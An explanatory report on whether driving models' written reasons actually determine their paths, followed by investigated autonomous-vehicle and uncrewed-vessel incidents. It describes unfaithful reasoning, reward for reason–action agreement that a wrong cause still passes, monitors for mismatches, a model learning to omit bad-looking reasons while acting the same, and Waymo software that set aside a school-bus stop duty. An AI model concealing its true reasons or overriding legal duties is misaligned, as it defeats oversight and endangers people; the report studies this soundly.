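Some driving models write a reason at every planning step. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short reason and plan about six seconds of movement. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to write the reason.

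In the first of three training stages, Nvidia's model learned to predict movements from recorded human driving. In the second, it learned to imitate written reasons for drivers' decisions in 700,000 video segments. To write a reason, an annotator watches the two seconds before a decision and lists possible causes. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and joins cause and decision in a sentence. Language models such as GPT-5 did much of this labelling.

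Nobody asked the drivers why they acted, so the reasons in the training data are an observer's guesses. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a similar method, in which vision-language models label the recorded movement with the reason that fits it best. A model trained this way learns to write what an observer would find plausible. When driving, it writes the reason before planning the movement, but it learned from explanations that people and programs made up afterwards.

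In the third stage, the model tried out answers and received rewards for good reasons, for agreement between reason and movement, and for safe, smooth paths. To score agreement, software translates the planned path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and compares them with the action in the text. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. Nvidia tested the effect of each reward on a small version of the model:

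| Training | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded its model only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons improved but matched the car's driving less often. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the driving fixed this, although Nvidia used the same rule to give the reward and to test the result. The rule also checks only whether the stated action matches what the car does, not whether the stated cause is the real one. A model that wrote "slowing for the cyclist" while slowing for a pedestrian would still score 1 for agreement.

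Nvidia's list of decisions includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, such as the stalled vehicle. However, human annotators first discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving. This is sensible for teaching good driving, but it may also remove justified departures from the rules and leave the model with few examples of how to explain them.

### Does the written reason steer the car?

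Even when a model writes its reason first, the path it then plans may not depend on that reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that in the Alpamayo design, the part that plans the path uses the images and the car's past motion as well as the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other designs in which the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

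Manalu and colleagues tested the connection between the text and the path by editing the text, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the images the same. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average, compared with 3.28 metres when they blanked out the cameras. For another model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

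They also edited the images to erase the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned that object, but the new paths did not always follow the new reasons.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a stronger effect. When researchers inserted text about a car into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning on an empty simulated road, the vehicle covered 20 metres less in the first 5.9 seconds. The two findings are compatible, because the images of an empty road contain nothing else for the model to respond to, while in real traffic the images seem to have more influence. The simulated roads also differed from the model's training data, and on one of them the model sometimes hallucinated speed bumps and animals.

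The text a planner receives can also mislead it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested GPT-4o with false information in its text input. The model described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false information.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons by hand. They called a reason reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that was not there or that the images did not clearly show. Only 16 of 42 reasons for lane changes were reliable, as were 3 of 10 reasons for speeding up to overtake. In one case, the model proposed moving left to overtake while an oncoming car was in the opposite lane.

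Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. This left 74 of the 150 reasons, about half, that were reliable and matched it. The researchers chose varied scenes, so this is not the rate in everyday driving. None of the 150 reasons proposed briefly leaving the lane to pass an obstacle, because the model rarely or never gives that reason. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on the solid-line case.

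Yu and colleagues measured the path relative to the lane, because following a bend can look like a lane change. Manalu and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than half of Alpamayo-1.5's paths ended on the stated side, but they looked only at where each path ended, so bends in the road may have exaggerated the mismatch.

Agreement alone would not make an explanation faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, break a written explanation into a scene description, a justification and a decision. They check five links, from the camera image to the description, from there to the justification and the decision, and from both of these to the path. Each link R is 1 if its two ends are consistent and 0 if not, and the total is the product:

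F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single broken link makes F zero. If each link held independently 95% of the time, all five would hold 77% of the time. Even if F is 1, the model may have derived the path directly from the images and written text that is consistent with the path but did not influence it. Ruling this out requires changing the text and checking whether the path changes to match.

Foutter and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of answers that Alpamayo models gave before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If the reasoning determined the path, a better path should usually come with better reasoning.

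### Useful to an operator, weak as evidence

A written reason can help a remote operator even if it did not cause the manoeuvre. An operator who reads "Diver flag to starboard" knows where to look and can check the reason against the camera within seconds. However, a reason can sound right and still miss the hazard, so the display should mark the object the reason refers to.

An investigator wants to know what caused the manoeuvre, but the model's stated reason alone does not prove this. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a model's written reasoning as evidence should test whether it represents how the model reached its answer. Suppose a car's model writes "passing the stalled van, opposite lane clear" and the car then crosses the solid line. The investigator could erase the van from the images, add an oncoming car, or replace the stated reason with its opposite,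 rerunning the model after each change. If the path stays the same when an oncoming car appears, the clear lane was not a reason for crossing.

These tests again depend on stored inputs and software, and also on the model's random settings. Semantic Lookout's models ran on their providers' servers, and a provider may change or withdraw a model before an investigation begins. Christensen and colleagues suggest running smaller open models on board or in the operations centre, mainly for reliability. This would also preserve the evidence. They have not tested whether their model's stated reason determines its choice of path.

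A mismatch between the stated reason and the path is a warning that the path may be unsafe. In Yu and colleagues' sample of reliable reasons, 27% of the paths that contradicted the reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched it. The team built monitors that flag mismatches automatically and scored them with F1, which balances missed mismatches against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor. Adding lane positions to the monitors' input raised the scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. False alarms remained common, so a flagged mismatch is better suited to selecting cases for review than to stopping the car.

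If a company penalises a model for writing reasons that look bad in a log, the model can learn to leave those reasons out without changing what it does. A car trained never to write "crossing the line to save time" might still cross the line for that reason.

### A conventional planner as a check

Developers already combine language models with conventional software. DriveVLM-Dual, cited in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), pairs a vision-language model with a conventional driving system. Nvidia's full system contains a safety evaluator and classical driving tools alongside Alpamayo, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. In Semantic Lookout, conventional software draws and filters the paths before the language model chooses one.

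The main argument for this arrangement is that a conventional planner does not need the text to reject a path that leads to a collision. A general model may also be the better choice for working out what a flag means, and a planner for deciding how to steer. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes than general models with the same language component.

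Combining a language model with a planner could also produce better evidence of why a ship left its route. The language model could report a hazard, its position and a distance to keep, such as "diver flag, 80 metres ahead, keep 50 metres away", and the planner would then choose a path that avoids that zone. Because the stated reason would be an input to the planner, an investigator could delete the zone and run the planner again to see whether the ship would have stayed on its route. A separate rule checker could record whether the detour broke the COLREGs.

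The planner cannot check whether the flag is there. If the model misses the flag, there is no zone, and if it reports an animal that isn't on the road, the car brakes unnecessarily. A planner that treats every traffic rule as absolute could also block a justified departure, such as crossing a solid line to get away from a fire. To allow this, the planner would need ranked rules or a person who can approve the manoeuvre.

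Future models may also stop producing written reasons. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) presents a model that reasons without words, by proposing short movements and predicting their results. This may connect the reasoning more closely to the driving, but an operator could not read that reasoning, so any explanation would have to come from another part of the system.

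## Accidents and incidents in which a vehicle's decision had to be explained

Accident investigators often have to establish more basic facts, such as what the vehicle detected, before they can test whether the stated reason for its decision was the real one. Most published investigations concern cars in the United States.

### Tempe, 2018: detection without prediction

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board's investigators found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as Bus & Motorcoach News reported, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path.

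The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and by the European Commission's braking figures it would need about 31 metres to stop. But the software kept changing its label for her and, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reset its tracking each time. A tracker works out which way an object is moving by comparing successive positions, so each reset discarded the evidence that she was walking into the car's path.

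About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 21 metres away. Uber's developers had switched off the car's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, so the car slowed gradually. It alerted the safety driver about 0.2 seconds before impact.

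Investigators learned in detail what the software did from the stored data, but they had to examine the company to learn why Uber was testing the car on public streets in that condition. Fortune (2019) reported that the test unit had no standalone safety division. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and the driver in this car was watching a video on a phone.

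Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 40 mph that leaves over 70 metres, so the car could have stopped. This contrastive explanation compares two versions of the software in the same scene. However, Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

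### San Francisco, 2023: when the standard procedure was the danger

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then began its standard pull-over manoeuvre with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over after a crash usually makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the car should have departed from the procedure and stayed where it was. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and blamed three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*,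 the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position.

These errors explain the pull-over but do not justify it. The case also exposes a weakness in any logging scheme that records reasons only when a vehicle breaks a rule. This car followed its procedure, so such a scheme would not have recorded why it pulled over.

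If the car had sent its reason to a remote operator, the message might have read "Side impact, pulling over". That would have sounded sensible, but the operator needed to know that the car had lost track of the pedestrian. Developers should therefore make the software check that nobody is under or beside the car before any movement after a collision, and log the evidence for that check.

### What Cruise told the regulators

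GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had reported the crash. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October.

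At meetings that day with the San Francisco Mayor's Office, NHTSA and California's DMV, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second, nine-pane video that showed the robotaxi dragging the woman, but its staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to let the "video speak for itself" and assumed that officials would ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Journalists saw only a video that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman.

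Even with a perfect connection, an official could easily have missed the pull-over, because the video had nine views to follow in 45 seconds. An official who noticed it would still not have known why the car moved, because the video only recorded events. An adequate account would have stated that the car moved again after stopping, how far it dragged the woman, which errors led to the movement and what the car should have done instead.

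The DMV did not accept Cruise's account and suspended its driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. The DMV said it had learned about the pull-over from another agency. A forensic review of Cruise's systems could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers also could not tell whether employees who had opened the incident database had looked at photographs showing that the car had moved.

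In its statement, Cruise stressed the finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those oral briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its written 30-day report to NHTSA. An earlier written report omitted the dragging, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that this report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

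### School buses: one violation, several causes

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported 19 more violations by Waymo vehicles.

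Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident describes a failure of perception. The company said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not detect the bus's signals, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because of a different fault, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature keeps its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release in August had changed how the cars predict what others will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". After the update, the software no longer put getting out of the bus's way above the duty to stay stopped.

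This is an unusually clear public account of software setting a rule aside for a bad reason. It happened only because the software both wrongly predicted that the car was blocking the bus and put that concern ahead of a legal duty. According to Waymo, the feature had existed earlier without causing this behaviour, so the wrong priority may have been in the software for some time before a change to another component exposed it. A regulator who had asked for a list of the software's priorities might have found the fault before it led a car to pass a bus.

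The account describes the behaviour in general terms, not incident by incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and said that no collisions had resulted. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. The Austin school district reported five incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. The update took almost two weeks to reach every car, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. To tell whether the update had failed, investigators would need to know which software version each car was running at the time.

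An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

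The software had correctly stopped the car, but a human agent then gave it the wrong answer. Its question combined two, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB's preliminary report does not specify what the agent saw on the screen. In Germany, technical supervisors must have enough data to assess a manoeuvre before they approve it. Two separate questions and a close-up of the stop arms would have been a better basis for a decision than a single yes-or-no question.

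In each of these incidents, a car passed a stopped school bus. Video from the bus can prove the violation, but investigators need Waymo's internal records to determine whether the signal was hidden, the software's priorities were wrong, or an agent made a mistake. Each cause needs a different remedy, since changing the software's priorities, for example, would not stop an agent from wrongly answering "No".

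NHTSA has not accepted that the recall solved the problem. In November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the update was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The review will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out further violations, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

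### The questions a regulator now asks

The letter that NHTSA sent to Waymo in December 2025 shows what a regulator wants to know about such decisions. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for a record, an explanation and a justification, although it did not use those terms:

| What NHTSA asked for | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Video from 30 seconds before a possible violation to 30 seconds after it | A record of events |
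| Matching graphics of the car's planned paths, the predicted paths of others, and their speeds | A record of what the software predicted and intended |
| Video of any remote assistance | A record of the human part in the decision |
| A "brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each possible violation | The cause of the decision |
| The criteria for passing a stopped school bus, and why Waymo believes its approach is lawful | A justification of the policy |

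If the driving can't be fully understood from the video and graphics, Waymo must also show other elements of perception or planning that influenced the decision. This is a sensible safeguard because investigators can compare the company's explanation with the software's predictions. In an earlier investigation, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain decisions.

The letter does not explicitly include questions about what alternatives the car had in each case or why the software rejected them. For a stopped school bus, the alternative is obviously to wait, but if a car swerved across a solid line, investigators would have to ask about the alternatives separately.

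The public learns much less than the regulator. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that NHTSA is examining whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school, which is a question about safe speed. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces NHTSA's questions, including the request for a brief explanation of the decision, but contains none of the company's written answers. Waymo may have good commercial reasons for keeping them confidential, but outsiders cannot judge the explanation or learn from it.

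In the same crash, unlike the one in San Francisco, a person took part in the decision to move the car after the impact. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Someone who knows that a pedestrian has been hit can at least ask where the pedestrian is, although the agent's error in Austin eleven days earlier shows that human involvement does not guarantee a correct decision.

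Public recall notices usually describe a fault in a sentence or two. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The flood notice at least separates detection from response, since it says the car can detect the water and still keep going. For the hand signals, an investigator would also need to know whether the car failed to detect the officer's hand, which calls for better perception, or detected it and set off anyway, which calls for different priorities.

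### Collisions with uncrewed vessels

Public investigations of autonomous ships are much rarer. On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and an uncrewed survey vessel, X-18, collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm in the North Sea. Riviera reported that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) had opened an investigation. The MAIB does not appear to have published a final report yet.

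CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a similar accident, possibly the same one. CHIRP is a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from people in the industry and publishes them without names. The crew transfer vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's bright reflection, and its crew did not see the low-lying uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately after the collision.

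That account gives a reason for the crewed vessel's behaviour but none for the uncrewed one's. To judge its decisions, investigators would need to know:

- whether software or a remote operator was steering
- when it detected the other vessel, if it did
- whether it had to give way or stand on
- whether it considered turning, stopping or sounding a signal
- what the remote operator could see, and when an alarm sounded

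If the data were stored only on board, they may have gone down with the vessel. The code for autonomous ships calls on companies to protect on-board logs during an incident, but the surest way to protect a small craft's logs is to send the important entries ashore as it makes each decision. These would include its track of each nearby vessel and its chosen manoeuvre, which amount to far less data than video.

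Another confidential report, CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number*, describes how an uncrewed vessel and its support vessel left a fuelling jetty and ended up among a crowd of yachts entering the harbour. Neither vessel had room to manoeuvre safely. Every action available in such a situation may carry some risk, so a good explanation would compare the options. It would also cover the decision to leave the jetty, which may have been the last chance to make a safe choice.

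There are so few reports that nobody outside the industry can tell whether uncrewed vessels give way in time, whether their operators understand what they are doing, or how often either departs from the COLREGs. Both CHIRP reports also concern small craft, so they are of little use in predicting how a large autonomous cargo ship would behave.

### Which questions the records answered

| Case | Data that answered questions | What was missing or is still unknown |
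|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Detection times, changing labels, planned manoeuvres, video of the driver | A correct prediction of the pedestrian's path, which the software never made |
| Cruise, the crash | Video, the collision type assigned by the software, Exponent's analysis of the errors | Reliable data on the woman's position after the impact |
| Cruise, the disclosure | Messages, documents and interviews | Which video the DMV saw, and who had looked at the photographs |
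| Waymo, the recall | Field monitoring, software versions, citations | The causes of the incidents after the update |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Bus camera video, the car's question and the agent's answer | What the agent saw, and which part of the question "No" answered |
| Uncrewed vessel in the CHIRP report | The crewed vessel's account of the glare | What the uncrewed vessel detected, and who or what was steering it |

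The road records are better at showing what a vehicle detected and did than what people knew and saw. Because a remote agent's answer can determine what the car does next, a company should store the image and question the agent received, along with the answer, in the same log as the car's own data.

None of these records contains a justification in the legal sense. The most detailed explanations, from Uber, Exponent and Waymo's recall report, all describe errors. They show that a company can often explain a bad decision from stored data, but not that it could use such data to prove that a good decision was necessary. Even a stored comparison with the rejected alternative depends on accurate data. In San Francisco, comparing pulling over with staying put would have been useful only if the software had located the woman correctly.

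### Why investigated failures are a biased sample

Investigations and court cases usually follow a crash, an injury or a complaint, and companies have little reason to publish cases in which a vehicle departed from the rules and the outcome was good. Published cases therefore make departures seem to go wrong more often than they do, and many departures that were unjustified but harmless may go unpublished.

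Suppose a fleet crosses solid lines 10,000 times in a year and 50 of those crossings are unjustified. Ten of the 50 lead to a crash or complaint, and five of the justified crossings also attract a complaint. The public hears of these 15 cases, two-thirds of them unjustified, although only 0.5% of all crossings were, and never hears of the other 40 unjustified crossings. An engineer who learned only from the public cases would probably make the cars too reluctant to cross, and would still miss most of the mistakes.

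Calculating a violation rate also requires counting the encounters without a violation. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a rate of 9.5% over 200 encounters, but about 0.1% over 20,000. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on a recall. That comparison helps in judging how dangerous the cars are, but it does not explain any of their decisions.

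The source of an account also affects how far it can be relied on. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Smith points out that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Uber's claim about its new software and Waymo's description of its fault also came from the companies. Such accounts can be accurate, and the companies have the best access to the data, but an investigator should be able to check them by rerunning the software.

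Case evidence is most useful for showing that something can happen. A single case of a pedestrian being dragged shows that a standard pull-over can be the wrong response, and a mistaken "No" shows that human approval can fail. To learn how often vehicles have good reasons for departing from a rule or procedure, regulators would need a random sample of such decisions, including uneventful ones, with the same video, predictions and explanations that NHTSA requests after a violation.
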